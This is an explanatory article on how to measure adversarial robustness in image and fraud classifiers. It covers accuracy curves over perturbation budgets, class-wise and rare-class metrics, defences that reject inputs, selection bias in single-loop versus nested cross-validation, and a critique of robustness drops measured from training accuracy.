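A model's accuracy at a budget of 8/255 does not determine its accuracy at 4/255 or 12/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 models with up to 15 attacks and plotted accuracy against the budget. On CIFAR-10, TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training, was more accurate under white-box attacks than the standard version by Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues concluded that a comparison at one budget can't establish that one defence is better than another, and urged researchers to use curves of accuracy against budget as their main metric.

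The crossing matters less than it might seem, because a budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times what either model had trained against. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and 0.15 is close to that. At 8/255, TRADES was ahead by 56.8% to 48.3% under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. Curves are most useful when they cross at budgets an attacker might plausibly use.

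The same information can be collected input by input. Let d be the smallest change that makes the model err on a given input, with d = 0 if the model errs already. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of inputs with d greater than ε, and the median of d is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. The mean of d equals the whole area under the accuracy curve:

$$\text{mean}(d) = \int_0^\infty A(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

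The invented example below has five images and two models, with d in units of 1/255.

| Model | d for each image | A at 4/255 | A at 8/255 | A at 12/255 | Median d | Mean d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 2, 9, 9, 10 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 9 | 6.2 |
| V | 5, 6, 7, 20, 20 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 7 | 11.6 |

Model U is better at the standard budget and on the median, while Model V is better at the smaller and larger budgets and on the mean, which two very resistant images pull up. Comparisons of real models can also depend on the measure. Dong and colleagues found a median d of 0.008 under the basic iterative method both for a defence that compresses images as JPEG files and for ADP, a group of networks trained to make different predictions. At 8/255, however, the first had an accuracy of 3.2% and the second 12.2%. An attack may also find a successful change but miss a smaller one, so a measured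 d, like a measured robust accuracy, can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it.

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the attacker's effort, counted in steps or in queries to the model. They consider a defence that breaks after 100 attack steps more resistant than one that breaks after 10, even if accuracy falls to zero in both cases. This distinction matters little for white-box attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

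The attacker's effort matters more in query attacks, since a system's owner can limit queries or watch for suspicious ones. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, kept 79.7% accuracy against one query attack limited to 20,000 queries. A different query attack with the same limit cut accuracy to 48.6%, and a white-box attack cut it to 23.5%. A company that keeps its model private and limits queries might reasonably consider all three figures, but it would be unwise to rely on the 79.7%.

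### Which inputs the model gets wrong

Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes. One model gets 50% of the attacked images right in every class. Another gets 55% right in nine classes and 5% in the tenth. Both have a robust accuracy of 50%, but the second is much worse for anyone who cares mainly about the tenth class.

The robust accuracy of adversarially trained models can differ by more than 30 points between classes, according to work by Benz and colleagues cited in *GF-Score* (2026). When Croce and colleagues broke down RobustBench results by class, the models did especially badly on "deer" under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not under $\ell_2$ attacks. Which classes are weak therefore depends on the threat model as well as the training.

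It is less clear whether a rise in average robustness makes the classes more or less equal. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training can create severe disparities between classes while it raises the average. But Croce and colleagues compared models that were already robust and found smaller disparities in the more robust ones. Part of this pattern comes from their measure, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes divided by the average. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while average accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the measure improves from 0.375 to 0.25, although the classes are as far apart as before. The relative drop has the same problem. Even by this measure there were exceptions, such as MART, another form of adversarial training, which had larger disparities than other methods with a similar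 robust accuracy of around 57%.

Recent work therefore often looks at the class with the lowest robust accuracy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) proposes a coefficient that combines this figure with the average, but it's simpler to report both. The worst-class figure is noisier because each CIFAR-10 class has only a tenth of the test images, which makes the standard error about three times as large at the same accuracy. The lowest of ten noisy figures also tends to be somewhat too low.

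Accuracy is least informative when one class is rare. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) studied fraud detection on about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. A program that labels every payment legitimate would be 98.8% accurate on this data while catching no fraud. No attack could lower that accuracy, because the program ignores its input.

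Their undefended detector caught 58% of frauds when its threshold was set to flag 1% of legitimate payments. The table applies these rates to 100,000 payments, 1,200 of them fraudulent, and adds two hypothetical attacks that hide frauds from the detector. Recall is the share of frauds the detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real frauds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

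| Case | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything labelled legitimate | 0 | 0 | 98.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Detector, no attack | 696 | 988 | 98.5% | 58% | 0.48 |
| Detector, attack hides half of these frauds | 348 | 988 | 98.2% | 29% | 0.27 |
| Detector, attack hides all frauds | 0 | 988 | 97.8% | 0% | 0 |

The useless program has higher accuracy than the working detector, and an attack that completely defeats the detector lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 points. Recall and F1 show the damage clearly. A defence that restored detection of all 696 frauds would raise accuracy by 0.7 points, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

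Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a detector that flags every payment has a recall of 100%. It should be reported at a fixed false-alarm rate, but a different rate may give a different ranking. Melo and colleagues therefore used a partial AUC. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which shows recall at every false-alarm rate. They counted only the area up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.005. The rest of the curve matters little to a bank, which couldn't investigate the 9,880 false alarms that a rate of 10% would produce in this example.

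The undefended detector had a partial AUC of 0.42. In the attacks, a simulated fraudster could change the amount, time, location or card of a fraudulent payment, within a total cost based on interviews with fraud experts. Legitimate payments didn't change, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate stayed the same and the comparison was fair. Adversarial training prevented losses of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended detector did no better than guessing. Without an attack, adversarial training lowered partial AUC by 4% to 7%. These figures depend on the costs assigned to each change, which Melo and colleagues describe as illustrative, but the metric suits the problem well.

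### Models that can refuse to answer

Some defences try to detect altered inputs and reject them instead of classifying them. Their scores depend on how the researcher counts rejections. Suppose a detector rejects 90% of attacked inputs and the classifier mislabels the rest. The system scores 90% on attacked inputs if a rejection counts as a success, but 0% if only a correct label does.

The appropriate rule depends on what the attacker wants. A rejection stops a fraudster who needs a payment to go through, but for a vandal who wants a self-driving car to ignore a road sign, it may be almost as good as a wrong label.

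The rejected clean inputs are easier to overlook. Out of 1,000 clean inputs, the system in this example accepts 900 and, if the detector is no more likely to reject easy inputs than hard ones, labels 855 correctly. A paper that reports accuracy only on accepted inputs will give 95%, but users get a correct answer for only 85.5% of clean inputs. In the extreme case, a system rejects everything and no attack can fool it. When attacks are rare, most rejections will be mistakes. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then out of a million inputs the system will correctly reject 900 attacks and wrongly reject 99,900 clean inputs.

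Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers report how rejecting inputs affects clean accuracy and plot a ROC curve, which here shows the share of attacked inputs rejected against the share of clean inputs rejected at each threshold. They add that a system may be allowed to reject an adversarial example but still be expected to classify an image that is merely noisy, so tests should include ordinary noise too.

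Detection also matters when choosing a budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at 8/255, the changes made by AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard collection of attacks, are so conspicuous that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. If so, the leaderboard ranks models by their resistance to attacks that would rarely succeed in practice. The high detection rates are a good reason to test the detector and the classifier together, but they don't establish that attacks at 8/255 are harmless, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for changes that fool both it and the classifier, and Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests against attackers who don't adapt.

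### When one figure is enough

There is a good case for ranking models by robust accuracy alone. By the time of RobustBench there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues complained that it was often unclear which defences worked. Agreeing on one figure beforehand prevents researchers from picking whichever combination of budget, class weighting and summary index favours their method. It also makes later research possible, since Bunzel could compare 186 models only because the leaderboard had tested them all the same way.

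Besides ranking models, the leaderboard shows their clean accuracy beside their robust accuracy, marks those that used extra data and records any lower robust accuracy that an outside attack has achieved. To keep the standard attack's results meaningful, it accepts only models that give useful gradients, behave deterministically and don't run an optimisation process while classifying. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions could bias the ranking.

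Robust accuracy is a reasonable headline figure for comparing training methods on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, no mistake is worse than another, and every model must give a label. It still needs clean accuracy next to it, and the ranking holds only for the stated budget. The case for using it as the headline figure doesn't carry over to fraud or malware detection, where the classes are unbalanced and one kind of error matters far more. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

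Most of the missing detail takes little extra work to supply. A researcher who has saved the model's answer to each attacked image can compute accuracy by class, recall and F1 without running another attack. A curve over budgets takes more computing, unless the attack already looks for the smallest successful change, in which case sorting the images by d gives the whole curve.

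## Is nested cross-validation needed when only the drop under attack matters?

Nested cross-validation can still be needed when only the drop under attack matters. Single-loop cross-validation tends to overstate accuracy, and this error cancels in the drop only under conditions that researchers can rarely check. In many cases, though, they can do without nesting because the dataset is large and they compare only a few settings, which keeps the error small.

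In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) argued that they could skip nested cross-validation because they wanted to measure relative degradation, and the absolute accuracies were secondary. They tested whether attacks built on a neural network also fool classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which are hand-designed features that summarise the directions of the edges in each part of an image. They tuned four classical classifiers by single-loop cross-validation with five folds. Under attack, these classifiers and a small neural network lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their clean accuracy.

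### The two procedures

Single-loop cross-validation has four steps:

1. Run k-fold cross-validation with one setting and average the scores.
2. Do the same for every other setting, on the same folds.
3. Pick the setting with the highest average, and report that average as the model's accuracy.
4. Train the final model on all the data with the chosen setting.

The trouble is in step 3, where one number both decides the winner and describes how good the winner is. Nested cross-validation, also called double cross-validation, uses different data for the two jobs:

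1. Split the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Split the remaining data into inner folds, and choose a setting by cross-validation on them.
3. Train a model with the chosen setting on all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Score this model once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

Different outer folds may lead to different settings, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including tuning, rather than how well any one model works. To get a model to use, the researcher tunes once more on all the data.

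Nesting takes more computing time. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and m settings, it requires $K_o(K_i m + 1)$ model fits (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Model validation in machine learning*). Five outer folds, five inner folds and 12 settings need 5 × (60 + 1) = 305 fits, while the single loop needs 60 plus one for the final model. The difference hardly matters for a decision tree that trains in seconds. But adversarial training with a 7-step PGD attack computes about eight gradients for each weight update instead of one, so 305 such fits take about as much computation as 2,400 ordinary ones.

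### Why the best of many scores is too high

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple explanation. Suppose that m settings all have the same true error, and that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest estimate is then below the true error unless all m estimates are too high, so

$$\Pr(\text{lowest estimate} < \text{true error}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

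With 12 settings this is 99.98%. The formula overstates the problem because it assumes that the estimates are independent. Every setting is scored on the same folds, so the estimates share some of their random error.

The bias depends on how noisy the scores are. If 12 settings each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.45 points. The highest of 12 independent scores is on average 1.63 standard errors too high, or about 2.4 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the bias falls to about 1.1 points. With the same correlation and 10,000 images, it would be about 0.3 points.

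Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, prove the general result, which holds because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. They list four things that affect the bias: the number of settings, the correlation between them, the sample size, and how far the best setting is ahead of the rest. If one setting is better than all the others by 10 points, it would have won anyway, so luck adds little to its score.

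Cross-validation also has a pessimistic bias. With five folds, each model trains on only 80% of the data, so it is usually a little worse than the final model. Nobody can know in advance which bias will be larger, but the optimistic one tends to be when the dataset is small and there are many settings.

### How large the bias is in practice

Varma and Simon measured the bias on at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. Every classifier therefore had a true error of 50%, which they confirmed on 20,000 new samples. After tuning, the cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method that assigns a sample to the class with the most similar average profile, and 41.7% for a support vector machine (SVM). On 18.5% of the datasets, the estimated error for shrunken centroids was below 30%, low enough that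 a researcher could easily mistake the classifier for a working diagnostic test.

The nested estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2% on random data, slightly above the true error of 50%. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the true error on random data is 50% at any sample size. A more likely cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class. On data with a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate for the SVM was 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

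Forty samples with 6,000 features is an extreme case. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 standard datasets and a classifier with only two hyperparameters. They compared tuning once on all the data with tuning afresh inside each of ten folds. Tuning once made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, with a median of 0.20. Cawley and Talbot point out that these differences are often as large as those between competing methods, so they matter when a paper claims an improvement of half a point.

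Simulations in chemistry gave the same result. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* studied models that predict a chemical's activity from its structure. It found that the outer-loop estimates were free of selection bias and the inner-loop estimates were untrustworthy.

### Choosing a model and reporting its accuracy

The best-known case for the single loop is *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018). Cawley had also co-written the 2010 paper on selection bias. Wainer and Cawley split each of 115 two-class datasets in half six times. They used single-loop and nested cross-validation to choose among 12 algorithms on one half, then measured how well the chosen algorithms performed on the other.

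The single loop and the nested procedure led to the same choice of algorithm in 62% of cases, compared with 8% by chance. Among only the three strongest algorithms, the choices matched in 71% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. When the choices differed, the two algorithms were usually about equally accurate. The average difference was smaller than the unavoidable error in estimating accuracy from a sample, so the extra computing had no practical benefit.

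This is good evidence for somebody who needs one decent classifier and has a few hyperparameters to tune, since each algorithm in the experiment had between one and three. It is much weaker evidence for somebody who wants to publish a robustness gain, because the experiment tested which algorithm each procedure chose, not whether the reported accuracy was right. Wainer and Cawley say their result doesn't apply to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm beats another.

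Among the 12 algorithms Wainer and Cawley compared, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, ranked first by single-loop scores but third by nested scores. It had three hyperparameters, one more than either of its two main rivals, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra one gave it more chances to benefit from luck.

A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect which model is chosen. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. Subtracting 10 points from each leaves their order unchanged, but 65% is a badly wrong estimate of the best model's accuracy. A relative drop is also a reported quantity, so ranking the models correctly isn't enough.

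### Whether the bias cancels in the drop

Suppose that cross-validation overstates clean accuracy C by b and robust accuracy A by a. The estimated relative drop is then

$$1 - \frac{A+a}{C+b}$$

If b isn't zero, this equals the true value, 1 − A/C, only if a/b = A/C, meaning that both accuracies are overstated by the same proportion. The estimate of the absolute drop is C − A + (b − a), which is right only if a = b. The table applies both formulas to a model with a true clean accuracy of 70% and a true robust accuracy of 42%.

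| b | a | Estimated C | Estimated A | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 42% | 28 points | 40.0% |
| 3 points | 0 | 73% | 42% | 31 points | 42.5% |
| 3 points | 1.8 points | 73% | 43.8% | 29.2 points | 40.0% |
| 3 points | 3 points | 73% | 45% | 28 points | 38.4% |
| 0 | 3 points | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 35.7% |

If there is any bias and the attack has any effect, the two drops can't both be correct. The bias cancels in at most one kind of drop, and only when the two errors are related in a particular way.

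There is no good reason to expect either relation. If a researcher tunes on clean accuracy, the winning setting probably owes its luck to borderline images that it only just gets right. Those are the images that an attack can flip most easily, so little of the luck would survive in the robust accuracy. This would put the model near the second row of the table, where the relative drop is too large. Tuning on robust accuracy would probably put it nearer the last row, where the drop is too small. (This is reasoning from how the selection works, and I know of no experiment that has measured it.)

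For Hsain and colleagues, the distortion was probably tiny. They compared three or four settings for each classifier. If their folds covered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, their nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy of 26.9% has a standard error of 0.2 points. Choosing the best of four equally good settings would then overstate accuracy by about 0.2 points at most, which turns a relative drop of 40% into one of about 40.4%. They could safely use a single loop because the dataset was large and the list of settings was short. With 200 images and a long list, the argument that only the relative drop matters would have failed. Scoring a model on the images it trained on is a separate problem and causes a much larger bias.

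### Defences with more settings than their baseline

A robustness gain compares two models, so the bias also has to cancel between them. If cross-validation overstates robust accuracy by $a_D$ for the defended model and $a_B$ for the baseline, the measured gain is too high by $a_D - a_B$. The same kind of error occurs when an attack falls short by different amounts on the two models.

Equal biases would not change the measured gain, but Cawley and Talbot found that biases often differ between models. They studied a common shortcut in which researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median settings for all the others. Three classifiers performed almost equally well under fair scoring. When only one of them, kernel ridge regression, was scored with the shortcut, it came out significantly better than the other two, and the whole difference was spurious.

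Using the shortcut for every classifier didn't make the comparison fair. On a heart-disease dataset, it overstated the performance of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.27. The two biases differed significantly on five of the 13 datasets, each time in favour of kernel ridge regression. In a further test, the shortcut inflated results most when the tuning method was least reliable.

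Extra hyperparameters are an obvious source of unequal bias. Cawley and Talbot also compared a model that used one scale for all input features with a version that used a separate scale for each. The second model is identical to the first when all its scales are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice it usually scored better on the tuning criterion and worse on the test data. On the heart-disease data its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler model. The second model was significantly better on only one of the 13 datasets.

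Many defences are related to their baselines in the same way. Adversarial training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, and a larger budget adds choices such as the number of attack steps and the weight given to altered images. Defences are therefore likely to have more selection bias than their baselines in many cases, although none of these studies tested a defence.

As a rough calculation, suppose the baseline has four possible learning rates, while the defence combines the same four with three training budgets and five loss weights, for 60 settings in total. Both models have a true robust accuracy of 40% at every setting, and the researcher picks each model's best setting by its robust accuracy on 1,000 images. If the settings' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best of four is too high by about 0.7 points on average, and the best of 60 by about 1.6. The defence would appear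 to gain about 0.9 points even though it has no effect. With 10,000 images, the spurious gain would be about 0.3 points.

In practice, settings are rarely all equally good, which reduces the bias. The bias could still account for a claimed gain of one point, but it is too small to account for a gain of ten.

### Where the attack belongs

Nested cross-validation was designed for ordinary accuracy, and an attack adds some decisions to it. A sound procedure for comparing a defence with its baseline is:

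1. Set aside the same outer fold for both models.
2. Choose each model's settings on the inner folds. If the selection rule uses robust accuracy, attack each inner model on images that it didn't train on.
3. Refit each model with its chosen settings on all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Attack each refitted model on the images of the outer fold, and record whether it classified each image correctly before and after the attack.
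5. Repeat for every outer fold, and compute C, A and the gain from the combined records.

A white-box attack in step 4 has to target the refitted model. Testing that model on images altered to fool one of the inner models is only a transfer attack, which can be far weaker than a direct one, as it was for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues.

Everything the defender learns or chooses must come from data outside the outer fold. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) applies this rule to every data preparation step, including scaling, filling in missing values and selecting features. For a defence, the rule also covers any filter that cleans the images and the threshold of any detector that rejects suspicious inputs.

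A white-box attacker may tune on the test images, for example by trying ten step sizes on each one and keeping whichever works. The result is still fair, because a real attacker could do the same. It becomes unfair if the researcher adjusts the defence after seeing the results.

Transfer attacks need more care because the surrogate model, which the attacker uses to build the altered images, has training data of its own. Hsain and colleagues used VGG16, an image network, as their surrogate. They trained it further on CIFAR-10 until it correctly classified 98% of the training images and 89% of the test images, then built their attacks from the full training set. The surrogate had already learned the correct labels of the images it was used to attack. A real attacker would mostly work with images that were new to the surrogate.

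It's hard to say which way this pushed the results. The surrogate correctly classifies almost every training image, which may give the attack a better starting point. But its gradients on those images may be specific to that network and transfer poorly. Hsain and colleagues found that single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD to every classical classifier, the reverse of the usual order, and they suggest that PGD overfits to the surrogate. Attacking images that the surrogate had memorised might have contributed to this. Repeating the test on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would show which way the choice of images affected the results.

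In a nested design, the safest approach is to train a new surrogate for each outer fold, using only data from outside that fold. This means training five surrogates instead of one. A single surrogate trained on a separate collection of images would also work, and would better match an attacker who has no access to the defender's data.

The leak is more worrying if the defence learns from the surrogate, for example by training on images altered to fool it or by copying its outputs. Information about the labels in the outer fold could then pass through the surrogate into the defended model and raise its score but not the baseline's. The effect is probably small with altered images, but copied outputs carry more information about what the surrogate has learned.

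### Cheaper ways to remove the bias

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a correction that needs no extra training. Single-loop cross-validation already produces a prediction for every input from every setting, each made by a model that didn't train on that input. They store these predictions in a table with one row per input and one column per setting. They then draw rows at random with replacement, pick the setting that does best on those rows, and score it on the rows that weren't drawn, about 37% of the total. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the scores to get the corrected estimate. Because each round uses different inputs for choosing and scoring, a setting's luck on the inputs used to choose it doesn't inflate its score.

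In simulations with 20 to 1,000 samples and 50 to 2,000 settings, the single loop overstated accuracy by as much as 17 points. The bias was worst in the smallest samples and approached zero in the largest. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was slightly too pessimistic. Its estimates were lower than those from nesting by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 samples. Tests on nine real datasets with 610 settings gave similar results, and single-loop scores were again too optimistic at sample sizes up to 100.

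An older correction, by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, also avoids extra training but is less reliable. It adds to the estimated error the average gap, across folds, between the overall winner's error and that of the best setting in the fold. If every fold contains a single input, some setting will probably get it right, so the correction can double the estimate. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that an estimated error of 70% could become 140%.

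The bootstrap method should extend to the drop under attack. The researcher would store two tables, one for clean images and one for attacked images, choose the setting from one of them, and compute both C and A on the rows left out. But any setting might be chosen in some draws, so the researcher may have to attack every image 12 times instead of once. This adds little computing time for a transfer attack, which uses the same altered images for every setting. For a strong white-box attack on a large network, it could use up much of the computing time saved by not nesting.

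With enough data, a fixed split into training, validation and test sets avoids the bias more simply than nested cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes separate, sufficiently large samples for training and testing as ideal but rarely possible in the life sciences. Image datasets are usually large enough. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a researcher can set aside 5,000 of the training images for validation.

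The table compares the costs for 12 settings and five folds, if the researcher tunes on clean accuracy.

| Procedure | Fits to measure accuracy | Attacks on each scored image | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 60 | 1 | Optimistic |
| Single loop with bootstrap correction | 60 | Up to 12 | Slightly pessimistic |
| Nested, 5 outer and 5 inner folds | 305 | 1 | Close to none |
| Fixed split, with a refit on training and validation data | 13 | 1 | None, if the test set is untouched |

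A test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of at most 0.5 points, which is small enough for most claims. With 200 images, the standard error could be 3.5 points, so it would make more sense to use every image for testing in turn.

The condition in the last row is strict. Raschka advises using a test set only once. A researcher who checks the test score after every change to a defence is running a single loop by hand, even if the paper describes a three-way split. A public test set that a field has used for years is not entirely untouched either, because researchers build on methods that scored well on it.

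Guidance from 2026 recommends nested cross-validation only in some cases. Baygin and colleagues say it is useful when the learning procedure involves choices based on the data, but may add little for a fully specified model tested once on a large, untouched test set. Barnard recommends it for small to medium-sized scientific datasets, and notes that the bias grows with the number of settings searched and shrinks only slowly as the sample grows.

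In robustness research, this suggests using a fixed split for large image collections, and nested cross-validation or the bootstrap correction for datasets of a few hundred medical scans or malware samples. A single loop of cross-validation is defensible if the possible bias is far smaller than the claimed gain. With 12 settings, 1.6 standard errors is a reasonable guide to the possible bias, although random differences between training runs would add to that bias.

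### What nesting cannot repair

Nested cross-validation assumes that the inputs in different folds are independent. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. If recordings from the same person end up in both training and test folds, the model can do well by recognising the person. Adding an inner loop doesn't fix this, and repeating the procedure only makes the wrong answer look more stable. The researcher has to keep all of a person's recordings in one fold. For claims about new people, the sample size is 30, not 600.

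The same problem can arise with adversarial examples. If a researcher creates five altered copies of each photograph, mixes them with the originals, and then splits the collection at random, almost every test photograph will have a near-copy in the training data. A model trained on altered copies could then score well and look robust by memorizing individual photographs. Splitting the original photographs before creating the altered copies prevents this. In fraud detection, payments made with the same card should stay in the same split if the detector has to work on new cards.

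Nested cross-validation also doesn't correct for a weak attack. It removes selection bias from the estimate of accuracy under the attack used, but that accuracy can be tens of points higher than accuracy under a stronger attack. Selection bias is usually a point or two, or less on a large dataset.

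## What happens when the drop is measured from training accuracy?

If researchers measure clean accuracy on training images, the drop under attack includes the loss of memorised answers as well as the harm the attack does. A model may classify a training image correctly only because it has memorised the label, then misclassify an altered copy that no longer matches closely enough. It might well have misclassified a new, unaltered image of the same kind too.

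Measuring from training accuracy can greatly exaggerate the drop an attack causes. *An experimental study in Real-time Facial Emotion Recognition on new 3RL dataset* (2023) reports an SVM with 99% accuracy, evidently on its training images, but only 29% on test images. If an attack on the training images only made them as unfamiliar as new ones, accuracy would fall from 99% to 29%. That is a relative drop of 71%, even though the model would do as well on the altered images as on ordinary new ones.

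Something similar, though less extreme, probably happened when Hsain and colleagues tested classifiers built on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG).

### How the experiment worked

Hsain and colleagues wanted to know whether HOG features protect a classifier from images altered to fool a neural network. HOG features summarize an image coarsely, so they might discard the fine patterns that an attack adds.

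They altered CIFAR-10 images with FGSM and PGD, using the gradients of VGG16. They then computed HOG features from the clean and altered images in eight configurations. These varied the size of the cells HOG divides an image into, the number of edge directions and the size of the blocks HOG normalises contrast over. Seven configurations had a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the eighth had 8/255. They trained the four classical classifiers and the small neural network only on clean features.

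Hsain and colleagues said they used a single loop because they were interested in relative degradation. They gave much the same reason for using accuracy as the only metric and for training the final models on all the data. This is a reasonable defence of using accuracy, since the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, but a poor defence of training on all the data, which leaves no images for a fair measurement of clean accuracy.

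### Signs that the clean figures are training accuracies

Hsain and colleagues' published algorithm fits each model on the full set of clean features, then records its accuracy on those same features and on the two altered versions. It has no step that sets any images aside. Their "original" accuracies therefore appear to come from training images, though they never say so outright and at one point call the three sets of features "test sets".

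The figures for the two neural networks are consistent with the drop being measured from training accuracy. AlexNet, which was used to test how well the attacks transfer to another network, had 90% accuracy on training images and 84% on test images. The results list its clean accuracy as 90%. They list VGG16's as 98%, which is also its training accuracy.

The best clean accuracy, 86.2% for a kernel SVM, would be unusually high on new images. Sen, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, cite an earlier result of 62.0% for the same general method, a kernel SVM on compressed HOG features. They reached 64.8% on the test set by adding several other kinds of feature. In *CIFAR-10 Image Classification Using Feature Ensembles* (2020), a neural network trained on HOG features reached 59%.

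The nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple example of how training accuracy can mislead. It labels an image by a vote among the three most similar training images. If the image is in the training set, it is one of those three, with the correct label. Suppose the features were useless, so that the other two labels were random draws from the ten classes. At least one of them would match the correct label 19% of the time, giving it a majority. All three labels would differ 72% of the time, and the correct one would be chosen in about a third of those ties. The classifier would therefore score about 43% on its training images and 10% on new ones.

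### The drops recalculated

The table covers C1, the configuration on which Hsain and colleagues tuned the four classical classifiers. The last column calculates the relative drop from the cross-validated accuracy instead of the "original" one.

| Classifier | Cross-validated | "Original" | Under FGSM | Published drop | Drop from cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 44.1% | −13.0% |
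| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 41.0% | 11.1% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 58.3% | 7.2% |

After the recalculation, the linear SVM has a larger drop than the kernel SVM, although the published drops make the kernel SVM look much more fragile. The kernel SVM's "original" accuracy is 41 points above its cross-validated accuracy. The linear SVM's figures barely change, since it has too few adjustable weights to memorise many of the images.

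The last column does not give corrected estimates, because the attacked images were also used for training. An altered image may still be similar enough to its original for the model to give it the memorized label. That would explain how the nearest-neighbour classifier could score higher on altered images than it did on unaltered ones in cross-validation.

Let T be clean accuracy on training images and H clean accuracy on new ones, with $A_T$ and $A_H$ the corresponding accuracies under attack. The published drop, in points, then has two parts:

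$$T - A_T = (H - A_H) + \left[(T - H) - (A_T - A_H)\right]$$

The first part is how much the attack lowers accuracy on new images, which is what readers want to know. The second is the advantage from memorising, minus whatever remains of that advantage under attack. Hsain and colleagues report T and $A_T$, and cross-validation gives an estimate of H, but they didn't measure $A_H$.

A model is unlikely to do better on attacked new images than on attacked images it has memorised. If it doesn't, and if the cross-validated accuracies are right, the true drops are at least as large as those in the last column and could exceed the published ones. The kernel SVM's true drop would exceed its published drop if its accuracy on attacked new images were below 13.9%.

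The cross-validated accuracies may also be wrong. The kernel SVM's accuracy of 33.4% is lower than the linear SVM's and only about half that of the kernel SVMs Sen and colleagues describe. This may be because Hsain and colleagues tuned it on a small part of the data to save time, though they don't mention doing so. If the kernel SVM's accuracy on new images were 62%, the relative drop would be at least 50% instead of at least 7%. Hsain and colleagues link to their code, so somebody could check this by running it with a proper split.

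### Controls that would separate the effects

One control is to attack the CIFAR-10 test images, which neither the surrogate nor the target was trained on. Carlini and colleagues note that attacked inputs usually come from the test set. Scoring each classifier on these images before and after the attack would measure H and $A_H$ directly.

Measuring the drop on held-out images would still not show whether the attack did anything that random noise wouldn't. To the target model, a transfer attack may be little more than a disturbance of a certain size. The natural comparison is random noise of the same size, made for example by adding or subtracting ε at each pixel with equal probability. FGSM also changes each pixel by exactly ε, so the two differ only in the pattern of signs.

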